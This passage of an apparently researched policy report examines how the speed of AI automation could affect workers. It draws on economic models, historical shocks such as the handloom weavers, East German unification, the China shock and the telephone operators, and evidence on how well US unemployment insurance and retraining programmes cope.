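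The assumed amount of automation matters more. The welfare bar at the reference capacity falls to 3.8% if AI takes over 25% of work instead of 35%, and rises to 9.9% if it takes over 45%. The model counts tasks in units of whole workers, so it leaves out firms that automate without dismissing anyone. Including them would shorten the queue.

### Skills that do not transfer

A single number for capacity doesn't show which workers can move into which jobs. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men changed occupations after two waves of innovation: electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing from 1900, and information and communication technology from 1980.

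After 1900, employment in the occupations that benefited grew quickly, and workers over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger workers. After 1980, pay in computer-intensive occupations rose within a decade, but their share of employment grew only after 2000, and almost all of that growth came from workers under 30. Over 40 years, this employment shift was about half as large as the earlier one.

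After 1980, pay rose before employment did, which helps to explain the delay. It suggests that employers wanted more people than were able to do the work. If firms had simply been slow to adopt computers, pay and employment should both have risen slowly. Adão and colleagues found that the tasks in the growing occupations of the computer era were much less similar to those in the rest of the economy than factory tasks were in 1900. A craftsman could learn to run a machine, but few experienced workers in 1980 had skills close to programming.

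When skills transfer this badly, an economy adjusts mainly as older workers retire and young ones train for different jobs. In the model that the three economists fitted to the computer era, people already working in 1980 could expect only about half of the eventual adjustment to happen during their careers.

Generational change can also happen only so fast. In the same model, one worker in 36 leaves each year and a young worker replaces them. At that rate, about 75% of the workforce turns over in 50 years, but only 8% in three. In a gradual transition, an occupation can shrink largely because fewer beginners enter it, which resembles the pattern among young workers in the payroll data. An abrupt transition requires workers to change occupations mid-career.

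AI might not follow the same pattern as computers. In *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (2025), Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar suggest that people may be able to use language models easily with the skills they already have, which could speed up adaptation, though more advanced applications might need rarer skills. But their evidence is about how quickly people move into growing occupations, so it gives less guidance about people whose own occupation is disappearing.

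For those people, the jobs they could most easily do may be disappearing as well. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) maps 306 US occupations by cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, and the occupations exposed to AI cluster together. A data analyst could move into market research with little retraining, but AI threatens market research too. Management might be safer, but the skills it requires are less like an analyst's. People retrained for the most similar available job could therefore be displaced again.

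Fan then used the map to compare a gradual shock with a rapid one. The gradual shock is earlier automation (robots, machinery and ordinary software), which has spread since 1985. Workers changing occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the resulting shifts in demand for labour, and the remaining third showed up in wages. In the rapid scenario, AI has as large an effect by 2030 as all this earlier automation. Workers changing occupations absorb less than a third of the shift at first, and another third over the following decades. The ability to change jobs offsets about half of the wage losses in the gradual case and about a third in the rapid one.

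The two cases differ in technology as well as speed, and robots and AI affect different occupations. This difference probably does not explain the result, because in Fan's long-run estimates cognitive skills transfer between occupations more easily than manual ones, which should help the workers whom AI affects. Even the gradual case left a wage gap of up to 50% between the occupations most and least exposed to automation.

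### When there may be no jobs to move into

All of this assumes the economy still has work for people to move into. In Levy Yeyati's model, the part of the economy that receives displaced workers starts with 65% of the workforce and can always take more at a lower wage. If AI eventually did all the work, that part would not exist.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how wages change as automation approaches that point. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that keeps rising. Production needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. As long as machines are plentiful, the tasks that only people can do limit production, and people earn good wages for doing them.

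Further automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks and crowds workers into fewer. Human labour stays scarce only while

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ),

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, and Φ the fraction of tasks that machines can do. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, the limit is at Φ = 10/11, or about 91%. Beyond it, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns no more than an equivalent amount of machinery.

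Wages give little warning of this. In one illustration with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They start to fall soon afterwards and lose about 85% of their value.

#### The race between automation and investment

Speed matters because capital can grow. Automation makes machines more profitable, so people invest in more of them, which makes human labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Its outcome depends on the rate of automation, meaning the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines become able to do each year.

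Suppose that some harder tasks always remain for people. With the values used in the paper's simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run, and the formulas give three ranges:

- Up to 9% a year, faster automation is good for workers. Each extra percentage point adds two points to wage growth.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down. They grow by 12% a year when automation runs at 12%, and by 6% when it runs at 15%.
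- Above 18%, investment cannot keep up. Wages fall to the level of the return on machines and stay there.

No real economy has sustained growth of 18% a year, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and should not serve as policy targets. If capital could grow by only 4% a year, the same formulas would put the two thresholds at 2% and 4%. Slower automation is still not always better for workers in this model, because below the lower threshold a slowdown would reduce their wage growth.

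The clearest case of harm from speed alone is a simulation in which AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse because the economy has too few machines to do all the tasks that can now be automated. Investment gradually makes up the shortage, and wages start to rise again around the ninth year. Nine years is a long time to live on savings, but a temporary income programme could in principle support people until then.

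#### When no tasks remain

If machines eventually learn every task, a slower pace only postpones the fall in wages. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years and over 5 years. In the 20-year case, wages grow a little at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while in the 5-year case they collapse after about three years. Full automation over 50 years would also end in a wage collapse, though many of today's workers would have retired by then.

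In the model, output still grows by 18% a year after wages collapse, and the typical household owns capital as well as earning wages. The harm would fall on people who own little besides their ability to work.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If AI also speeds up research, the resulting technical progress can raise wages again even after a collapse. But wages eventually fall if production depends on something in fixed supply, such as certain minerals, even when some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but do not combine them in one model. They also leave out the time and cost of changing jobs, so the queues in Levy Yeyati's model would come on top of any fall in wages.

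In the model's 20-year scenario, a government that held back automation to make wages grow as fast as possible would not need to intervene until year 14, when wages would otherwise start to collapse. From then on, it would keep some tasks for people even though machines could do them, and wages would keep growing. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually reach almost everything the economy could have produced with full automation.

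## What do past gradual and abrupt shocks show?

Past shocks differed in cause, size and place as well as speed, so none of them isolates the effect of speed the way a model can. Four of them still give some idea of what happens to people when their work disappears gradually or abruptly, and how much help they get.

| Shock | How fast | Jobs lost | Help in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms replace British handloom weavers | About 30 years | About 200,000 between 1820 and 1850 | Parish poor relief |
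| East Germany joins the West German economy | 3 years | 35% of all jobs | A complete modern welfare state |
| Chinese imports reach US factory towns | About 12 years | 2.0–2.4 million, under 2% of US jobs | Unemployment and disability insurance, and a special programme for trade |
| Mechanical switches replace US telephone operators | Overnight in each city, decades nationally | Most operators' jobs in each city | No public unemployment insurance until the 1930s |

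### Britain's slow revolution

British industrialisation was slow compared with the transitions discussed in the AI debate, yet wages lagged behind output for two generations. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%. The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers just as it was ending.

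Allen's explanation resembles Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment. New machinery made capital scarce and profitable, and the rate of profit roughly doubled. Owners invested much of their profit. Around mid-century the stock of capital caught up with the new technology, and wages then rose along with productivity.

Other historians doubt that workers' share of income fell at all. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of output and prices. To measure the labour share, he adjusted wages for the prices of what the economy produced instead of the prices of what workers bought. By this measure, the share rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and the growing share of profits came at the expense of landowners. Workers' purchasing power grew by only about 12% in the 50 years after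 1770, but output per worker grew by only 16%, so there were few gains to share.

If Crafts is right, Engels' pause is a poor precedent for AI, because people fear that AI will make productivity surge without workers sharing in the gains. Even if Allen's figures are right, they are averages across workers and don't show what happened to the people whom machines replaced.

#### The handloom weavers

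For those people, the evidence is much bleaker. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) describes how spinning machines first made weavers prosperous. Cheap yarn created a huge demand for weaving, and the number of handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. At best, they earned two or three times as much as a labourer. Their high pay also made it worthwhile to develop even a fairly crude machine to replace them.

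Power looms wove 10% of British cotton cloth in 1820, 55% in 1832 and 95% in 1845. Weavers' pay collapsed long before most of their jobs disappeared. Earnings plunged in the 1820s, but in 1832 there were still 227,000 handloom weavers, about 95% of the peak. By 1845 only 60,000 were left. By the middle of the century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a weaver. Someone who judged the power loom's effects by the number of weavers at work would have missed the worst of the harm for at least ten years.

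Low pay probably helped keep the weavers in work, because a machine saves less money when labour is cheap. Allen finds this pattern in Ulster, where manufacturers still wove linen by hand in the 1840s. They turned to power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made workers scarce and wages had risen. Slow displacement can therefore still hurt workers, who may keep their jobs only by accepting lower and lower pay.

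England had a safety net throughout. Under the Poor Law, each parish taxed local property to support its poor. But this help depended on where people lived, and Allen notes in his study of Engels' pause that the Poor Law paid men to stay in the countryside and reduced migration to the towns. In 1834, in the middle of the weavers' decline, Parliament passed a new Poor Law that aimed to give able-bodied people relief only in workhouses. Parliament also turned down the weavers' requests for a minimum wage. A programme that exists when a long transition begins may be less generous by the time most people need it.

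The weavers' children had better prospects because industrial Britain kept creating jobs in factories, offices and shops. The comparison therefore fits the early part of an AI transition, when one occupation shrinks while others grow. It gives little guidance about a time when machines could also do the new jobs.

### Polanyi on the rate of change

In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Polanyi (1944) made the classic argument that the speed of change matters in its own right. His main example is enclosure in England. From the late fifteenth century, landlords fenced off fields and commons that villagers had used for generations, and turned much of the land into sheep pasture. The Crown tried to restrain them for about 150 years. Many later historians called its laws useless because the landlords won in the end.

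In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi argues that this is the wrong test, because the laws succeeded if they slowed the landlords down. He thought that the rate of change was "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself", and that a government could influence the rate more easily. The harm depends on how fast people lose their livelihoods compared with how fast they can find others. Eight decades later, Levy Yeyati expressed the same idea algebraically as a queue.

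The historical evidence that slowing enclosure protected England is thin. Polanyi concedes that the anti-enclosure laws never seriously obstructed enclosure. Landlords had their own servants sworn onto the juries, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture. He doesn't estimate how much faster enclosure would have gone without the laws, so his conclusion that the Crown saved England from grave damage is closer to a conjecture than a finding. The Crown also gave relief to people who had lost their land, so even if its policy worked, the slower pace may not be the only reason.

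Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* accepts Polanyi's comparison of the two rates but objects that people who cite it often leave out the downsides of slowing economic change. The essay also points out that he was writing about a labour market with almost no public protection, unlike that of any rich country today. We need a more recent case to see what happens when a fast shock hits a modern welfare state.

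### East Germany after 1990

On 1 July 1990, three months before political reunification, East Germany adopted West Germany's currency, markets and social insurance. Its factories suddenly had to compete with western ones. Burda and Hunt (2001), in *From Reunification to Economic Integration*, report that employment fell by 35% between 1989 and 1992, and that industrial value added fell by more than 60%. Employment fell faster than even in the fast path of Levy Yeyati's model, which displaces 28% of the workforce in 4.4 years.

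Registered unemployment rose from officially zero to just over 15%. That figure excluded many people who had lost their work and were in early retirement, training schemes, make-work jobs or part-time jobs they had not chosen. With them included, joblessness reached 33%. The welfare state absorbed more than half of this joblessness, which therefore did not appear in the unemployment rate.

#### How much help there was

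Between 1990 and 2000, western Germany transferred more than DM 1.5 trillion to the east. The annual cost was about 5% of German GDP, which in 2000 equalled about a third of the east's output. Social benefits made up 40–45% of the transfers. They went out automatically, because easterners who lost their jobs now had the same legal entitlements as westerners. Germany also paid for new roads, telephones and buildings. The Economics Observatory puts total transfers over three decades at €2 trillion.

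This protected living standards very well. Burda and Hunt cite research showing that 81% of easterners saw their incomes rise during the transition. Consumption per person rose from 43% of the western level in 1991 to 73% in 1998, well above what the east's own output could have supported. Wages grew quickly for people who had work. *Transforming Institutions* (Findeisen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) links much of this early growth to workers moving rapidly between workplaces, so many people adjusted quickly even in this extreme case.

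Employment did not recover in the same way. The share of working-age easterners without a job rose from 17% in 1990 to 34% in 1992, and was still about 35% in 1999, after seven years of benefits, retraining and heavy investment. The 1990 figure overstates how much work there was to do, since a planned economy gives nearly everyone a job whether or not it needs them. But in 1999 the share without a job was also about eight percentage points higher than the west's 27%, a large gap after so much spending.

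East Germany therefore nearly meets the first of the three standards for a safe transition, that incomes hold up, but falls well short of the second, that people find a place in the economy. The European Commission (2004) reported a particular concern that the transfers were part of the problem, because generous benefits could make taking a job less attractive. Burda and Hunt put more weight on wages, which were too high for the east's productivity and discouraged employers from hiring.

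#### Who left, and how the rest voted

More than a million people, 6% of the eastern population, moved west between 1989 and 1991. People kept leaving long after the initial collapse. VoxEU reports net emigration of 870,000 before 1995 and another 770,000 by the end of 2013. Many of those who left were young and skilled, which made it harder for their home regions to recover.

The political effects have lasted too. *The Travails of Unification* reports that voters in the east have been more loyal than those in the west to the successors of the Communist party. More recently, eastern voters have supported Alternative for Germany, an anti-immigrant party, much more strongly than western voters have. The Economics Observatory cites a study which found that people affected by mass layoffs during privatisation still had less trust in institutions and a stronger preference for radical parties decades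 later. Two-thirds of former East Germans say they feel like second-class citizens.

Job losses cannot explain all of this. The east already voted further to the left before Germany was divided, and people are still less trusting in places where the secret police had more informers. But financial support did not make people content. Workers in towns such as Bitterfeld, where chemical plants had employed thousands, lost a profession and a position in the community, which benefits did not replace.

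German unification can be judged more favourably over a longer period. *The Economics of German Unification after Twenty-five Years* finds that regional differences in income, health and well-being are now little greater than those within western Germany, and that net migration has stopped. Production has converged much less, with eastern GDP per person still only 66% of the western level in 2023.

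#### How good a test is it?

Some of the damage came from choices that have no counterpart in automation. Germany converted East German marks into West German ones at one to one, which overvalued the eastern currency and contributed to the initial collapse (Hunt, 2009, *What Happened to the Blooming Landscapes?*). Unions then won large pay rises. Eastern wages rose from about a third of the western level at monetary union to about three-quarters in 1996, far ahead of productivity in the early years.

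The neighbouring countries suggest how much this mattered. By Burda and Hunt's figures, employment between 1989 and 1992 fell by about 9% in the Czech Republic, 11% in Poland and a fifth in Hungary. All three were also leaving communism, but without a rich partner to pay for it. The Czechs had sharply devalued their currency, which helped exporters and kept unemployment low for a time. The devaluation also let firms put off reorganising and contributed to a banking crisis in 1996–97, so the transition was milder at first but some of the harm came later.

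Two other differences matter more for AI, one making the transition easier and the other making it harder. East Germany's output fell by about 30%, whereas an economy that automates its work should produce more, so in principle there would be more to share. But East Germany could draw on West Germany, which the shock had barely touched and which had nearly six times its output, as well as working courts, banks and benefit offices. Westerners paid taxes on wages they were still earning, and easterners who could not find work at home could look for it in the west. If AI displaced people across a whole country at once, the country would have no such partner. The government would have to raise the money to support them from the owners of AI and from people who still had jobs.

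### The China shock

The surge of Chinese imports into the United States was slower and, for the country as a whole, much smaller. Imports grew fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and had mostly levelled off by about 2010. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the surge eliminated 2.0–2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. These losses would have been minor if spread evenly across the country, but they were severe in the towns where factories making furniture, clothes and toys were clustered.

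In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets that faced more competition from China with those that faced less. Each extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced households' yearly wage income by about $549 per adult, while government transfers rose by about $58 per resident. The different units make the comparison inexact, but transfers clearly replaced only a small part of the loss. In eastern Germany, most people's incomes rose during a far larger shock.

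The United States already had a programme for this, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which dates from 1962 and offers retraining and extended income support to workers who lose their jobs because of trade. In the same comparison, spending on it rose by 23 cents per resident, while spending on disability insurance rose by more than $8, over 30 times as much. Disability insurance is meant for people who cannot work, and few recipients ever return to a job, so it is an expensive substitute for retraining.

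One reason for the low use is that a group of workers, or their union or employer, first had to petition the Department of Labor and show that trade had contributed to the layoffs. Workers whose petitions were approved seem to have benefited. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Approval raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. In 2022 Congress let the department's authority to approve new groups lapse.

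The cause of a job loss would be even harder to establish under a similar programme for AI. Customs officials record every shipment of imported furniture, but nobody records the vacancies a firm never advertises because its software can do the work. Programmes that pay people regardless of why they lost their jobs avoid this problem.

The harm also lasted far longer than the shock. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment rates and incomes in the exposed areas were still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after import growth had levelled off. Few people had moved away. *Places versus People* (2025), by the same economists and colleagues, found that the total number of jobs in these areas had recovered. But most of the new jobs were in services such as health care and retail, and most went to young adults or immigrants. Former factory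 workers seldom moved into them, even though many stayed in the area.

The China shock was probably both more local and milder than an AI shock would be. Office workers are more spread out than furniture makers, so fewer towns would depend on a single endangered employer. But the American economy of the 2000s had plenty of growing industries that imports did not threaten, and it still took most of a generation to replace the lost jobs.

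### The telephone operators

Connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women in 1920. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, installed mechanical switches in more than half of its network, one city at a time. The transition was gradual nationally, with some exchanges keeping their operators for decades, but abrupt for the operators in any one city, because their exchange switched over in a single night and most of their jobs ended.

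James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this staggered timing to compare cities before and after the change. They found that the next generation of young women was just as likely to have a job as before, because growth in secretarial work and lower-paid service jobs, such as waitressing, made up for the lost positions. But ten years later, existing operators were more likely than operators in other cities to have stopped working, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid occupations.

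This is the most encouraging of the four cases, but an AI transition is likely to be harder for several reasons. A switchover removed only a small percentage of young women's jobs in a city. Operators were mostly young, and many would have left within a few years anyway. The machine could do only one task, so it could not replace the office work that women who would once have become operators found instead. Today's AI, by contrast, affects customer service and secretarial work at the same time.

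The early signs from AI also differ in which workers are hurt. In the payroll data, the shortfall is among young workers. Telephones and Chinese imports hurt existing workers instead, and young people starting their careers brought employment back. Past recoveries relied heavily on newcomers entering growing occupations. If AI widely closed off entry-level work, it would weaken the main way economies have recovered from earlier shocks.

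### Which losses bring help?

A slow transition gives people more time to adjust, but it may also give governments less reason to help them. The handloom weavers, who were scattered among thousands of cottages, became poor over 20 years, and Parliament did almost nothing for them. American factory towns got back a fraction of what they lost. By contrast, East Germans, whose whole economy collapsed within months, received one of the largest peacetime transfers on record. When the pandemic closed businesses almost everywhere in the spring of 2020, governments created enormous income programmes within weeks.

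This pattern may arise because slow losses are easy to blame on bad management or a worker's failure to move on, and because local losses affect few voters in most legislators' districts. Polanyi saw something similar in nineteenth-century England, where the abrupt creation of a national labour market provoked "powerful protective reactions" almost at once, without any earlier change in opinion.

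But a handful of cases can't establish that speed was the reason. East Germans were joining a country whose constitution and benefit laws treated them as equal citizens, and they could move west if conditions at home became too bad. Both facts would have pressured the government to help even if the collapse had taken ten years. A sudden shock in a country without these ties might have drawn much less help.

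Job losses can also cause a political backlash when the government does little to help. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) found that American districts with more exposure to Chinese imports moved away from moderate politicians. The United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018, long after most of the factories had closed. Resentment grew in both the United States and East Germany, although East Germans received financial support that Americans did not.

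An AI transition could combine the disadvantages of gradual and abrupt shocks. If it starts with a few occupations, the first people to lose their jobs may be treated like the weavers, as unlucky members of a declining trade. If displacement then speeds up and spreads widely, support for generous programmes may grow quickly. A legislature can raise benefits within weeks, but expanding the capacity to help workers adjust takes much longer.

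## Could today's safety nets grow as fast as the need?

In most rich countries, a displaced worker would turn first to unemployment insurance. The American programme is less generous than many, but the pandemic tested it unusually hard. *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) reports that weekly claims rose from 2 million in February 2020 to 30 million in May. Some of the failures that spring came from old software and too few staff, which a government could fix in advance. Others came from the programme's design, and a long AI transition would expose those more than the pandemic did.

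### From layoff to last payment

Suppose a customer service representative loses her job because her employer now answers most calls with AI. She applies to her state for unemployment benefits. Each state runs its own programme under federal rules and pays for benefits mainly with a tax on employers. *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes the conditions. She must have earned enough in recent work and have lost the job through no fault of her own. She must also be able to work, available for work and looking for it.

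The state then checks her claim with her former employer, who has a reason to object, because in most states an employer's tax rises when former staff draw benefits. A quarter of applicants report that their employer tried to contest the claim, according to Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a Columbia professor and former Labor Department official quoted in *AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026).

If the state accepts her claim, the first payment should arrive within two or three weeks. States are supposed to meet this deadline for 87% of first payments. They managed 61.2% in fiscal year 2022 and 69.1% in 2023, according to the Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025), even though unemployment was close to its lowest level in 50 years.

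Unemployment insurance was originally meant to replace half of a worker's wage, but Hertel-Fernandez says that in many states it now replaces closer to 30% or less. States also cap the weekly amount, so a well-paid office worker gets back a smaller share of their wage than a cashier. Payments traditionally last up to 26 weeks, but some states, including Arkansas, Florida and North Carolina, have cut the limit to 12. In Levy Yeyati's model, by comparison, the average move into new work takes nine and a half months even when hardly anyone else is waiting.

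Households cut their spending more when unemployment benefits run out than when they lose the job. Ganong and Noel (2017), in *Consumer spending during unemployment*, studied nearly 200,000 bank accounts. Spending on nondurable goods fell by 6% when people became unemployed, stayed roughly level while benefits lasted, and fell by another 13% when they ran out. The United States has no general cash programme for adults without children whose benefits have ended. Many adults who aren't working can get food assistance for only three months in three years. Some people turn to disability insurance, as they did in the factory towns after the China shock.

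### The people it misses

Most unemployed Americans never receive unemployment benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023) covers people who were unemployed in 2022 and had worked in the previous year. Only 26% had applied for benefits, and 14% had received any. Of those who had not applied, more than half thought they were ineligible, for example because they had quit or had not worked long enough. Another 17% expected to start a job soon, and about 10% did not need the money, disliked the idea of claiming, did not know about the programme or had trouble applying.

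These figures make the programme look somewhat worse than it is. Jobs were plentiful in 2022, and many of the unemployed had left work voluntarily or were returning to the labour force. Among people who had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 37% applied and 22% received benefits. Administrative records also give a higher total. *Unemployment Insurance Had Less Capacity to Cut Poverty in 2022* (2023), from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, cites Labor Department data showing that 25% of all unemployed people drew regular benefits in 2022. In 2019 the share was 28%, ranging from 10% in North Carolina to 59% in New Jersey.

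The Bureau's survey leaves out about a third of the unemployed, who had not worked in the previous year or had never worked. People looking for a first job cannot claim benefits because they have no past wage to insure. The programme normally excludes self-employed people too.

These gaps matter a great deal if AI's first effect is to reduce hiring, as the payroll data for young workers suggest. A graduate who cannot find a first job as a junior programmer does not qualify for the programme, because she has not lost a job. Even among unemployed people aged 16 to 24 who had worked in the past year, only 8% applied in 2022 and 3% received benefits.

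A fall in hiring would also barely show up in claims. Munis notes that new claims stayed between 200,000 and 250,000 a week over a year in which unemployment rose from 4.2% to 4.4%, and takes this as a sign that many people are not applying. But a drop in hiring could produce the same figures.

### The 2020 stress test

Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. The law added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit, extended eligibility to self-employed and gig workers, and gave extra weeks to people whose benefits had run out. According to figures that GAO cites, states took an average of 25 days to start paying the $600, 38 to start paying the self-employed and 50 to start paying for the extra weeks. The Labor Department told its auditors that even a swift launch of a new benefit programme would normally take at least 30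 months.

The pandemic was a harder test than even an abrupt AI transition might be, judged only by how many people needed money at once. The 28 million additional claims equalled about 17% of the labour force and arrived in three months. In Levy Yeyati's 4.4-year transition, displacement peaks at 8.75% of the workforce in a year. Some claims were duplicates, but even half as many would have been a steeper rise.

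Most of the money reached recipients. In 2020 states paid $572 billion to 31 million people. The $600 supplement raised the median replacement rate from 50% of lost wages to 145%, so most recipients had more income than when they were working. Ganong and colleagues cite an estimate that expanded benefits cut the official poverty rate by 1.4 percentage points. The true effect was probably larger, because the survey used to calculate the poverty rate captured only 40% of the benefits.

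Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022) found in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* that these generous supplements raised spending a lot but slowed job-finding only slightly. They attribute about half of the gap between this small effect on job-finding and earlier, larger estimates to the supplements being temporary and arriving when jobs were scarce.

Permanent payments during an AI transition might have a larger effect. A more basic difference is that many of the jobs lost in the pandemic came back. About 70% of people who left unemployment in the second quarter of 2020 returned to their previous employer, compared with 20% in normal times. A call centre that has replaced its staff with software will not rehire them. Pandemic claims had fallen below 6 million by September 2021, but displaced workers competing with many others for jobs might need support for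 years.

#### Delays and fraud

Some people waited much longer than average. Florida received about 73,000 new claims between March and May 2019, and 1.9 million in the same months of 2020. The state nearly doubled its staff, but some callers still waited eight hours or more. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025) examined six states and found that they paid 70% of initial claims within 21 days between April 2020 and September 2021. In Georgia, half of payments arrived within three weeks, but about 37,400 first payments took more than 120 days, according to the state audit *Unemployment Insurance Pandemic Response*. People who waited a month longer for their money cut their spending by ten percentage points more than people who waited less than a month.

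To pay faster, many states relaxed their checks. A later audit, GAO's *Unemployment Insurance*, estimates that fraud accounted for $100–135 billion, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The Labor Department thinks this estimate is too high. By May 2023 states had identified $55.8 billion in overpayments, fraudulent or not, and had recovered $6.8 billion.

#### Why everyone got the same $600

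The flat supplement was crude. A typical unemployed worker from the lowest-paid fifth received more than twice their old wage, while people who kept similar jobs through the pandemic earned less. Congress could have capped each person's benefit at their previous earnings, as 47 Republican senators voted to do, but states said they would need six to eight months to set this up, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020).

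To top up each person's benefit individually, states would have had to look up that person's past earnings, work out the regular benefit, and pay the difference. Every state had its own system, and many still used software from the 1970s. Adding $600 to every payment required none of these steps. Congress chose that amount because, together with the regular benefit, it would roughly match the average worker's wage.

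A flat payment would probably suit an AI transition less well than it suited the layoffs of 2020. Those job losses were concentrated in restaurants, hotels and shops, where wages were low enough for $600 a week to replace much of a worker's pay. The same supplement would replace little more than a third of the pay of an accountant who had earned $1,600 a week. A government that had not upgraded its systems would have to choose between paying everyone the same amount within weeks and paying amounts based on past earnings after months.

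### Extensions that start late

An automatic trigger is a rule that starts or enlarges a programme, without a new law, when an indicator passes a set level. The United States has had one since 1970 in its Extended Benefits programme, which adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment benefits, or 20 in some states, when a state's unemployment is high.

The basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the number of people drawing regular benefits divided by the number of jobs the programme covers. The 13-week average must be at least 5% and at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years.

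The insured unemployment rate leaves out people who never applied and people whose regular benefits have run out. If 28% of unemployed people draw benefits, as in 2019, an insured rate of 5% corresponds to an overall unemployment rate of roughly 16%. In Florida, where the share was 11%, overall unemployment would have to reach about 40% to produce the same insured rate. A larger share of the unemployed draw benefits in a recession, so the real thresholds are lower, but still high. States can adopt a second trigger that starts at an ordinary unemployment rate of 6.5%, but many have not.

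In 2020 claims rose so steeply that most states passed the threshold for extra weeks of unemployment benefits within a few months. The trigger is much less suited to a gradual transition. If unemployment rises a little each year, it may never reach the required 20% above its recent level. If it jumps and then stays high, the extra weeks eventually end because unemployment was also high in the previous years used for comparison. A fall in hiring might not move the indicator at all.

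In recessions Congress usually adds temporary programmes, which end on fixed dates whatever the state of the labour market. The $600 supplement stopped at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%. In June and July 2021, 26 states ended federal benefits early. A study cited by Ganong and colleagues found that over eight weeks, jobless workers in some of these states lost an average of $1,385 in benefits and gained only $93 in earnings.

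### Can retraining keep up?

Cash supports people while they look for work, but many displaced workers would also need help moving into another occupation. The main federal programme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), pays for training courses and job counselling. In a large randomised trial of its predecessor, one-to-one help from counsellors raised earnings within 30 months, but access to funded training did not.

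Sectoral programmes have done better. They train people for particular jobs in one industry, teaching skills that local employers need, and then help them find work. Lawrence Katz of Harvard and three co-authors reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by between just over a tenth and more than a third. But the programmes are small and screen applicants. The gains might shrink if they accepted everyone, or if thousands of graduates competed for the same local jobs.

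The most direct evidence about AI is encouraging. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who trained under WIOA with similar people who received only help with their job search. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from courses in skills that complement AI.

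Hyman and colleagues had data on 1.9 million training periods, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. However, people who choose a course may be more determined than those who only ask for help with a job search. One of the economists told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the trainees from highly exposed occupations were most often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. The results may therefore not apply to lawyers or software developers, who have more pay to lose and fewer jobs at a similar level to move into.

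A Google DeepMind paper, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), has gloomier findings, based on 23 million Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) records. Participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Their wages often rose, but this may be partly because people tend to enter the programme when their earnings are unusually low.

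The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The DeepMind paper measures exposure by how routine a job's tasks are, which suits older kinds of automation better than AI. Its records also far outnumber the periods of training, so most of them probably involve lighter help than a course. A reasonable reading is that training can help exposed workers change occupation, but the programme as a whole seldom does.

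Even good training would reach few people at its present scale. WIOA trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, about 0.02% of the labour force. In the peak year of Levy Yeyati's slower transition, about 4.5 million Americans would lose their work. If one in ten of them wanted a funded course, the programme would have to be 12 times its present size, or 40 times in the faster transition.

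Community colleges could retrain some displaced workers, and AI tutors might make teaching cheaper. But a course also needs instructors who know the new occupation and employers who want to hire its graduates.

### Stronger systems and missing ones

Denmark has a much stronger system. Most workers there voluntarily join an unemployment insurance fund. The funds replace up to 90% of past earnings for up to two years, but benefits are capped, so someone on an average salary gets roughly half. New graduates can claim without having held a job, at a lower rate and for a shorter time. People outside the funds can apply for means-tested assistance. Denmark also spends well over 1% of its national income on retraining, job placement and similar help, compared with about 0.1% in the United States.

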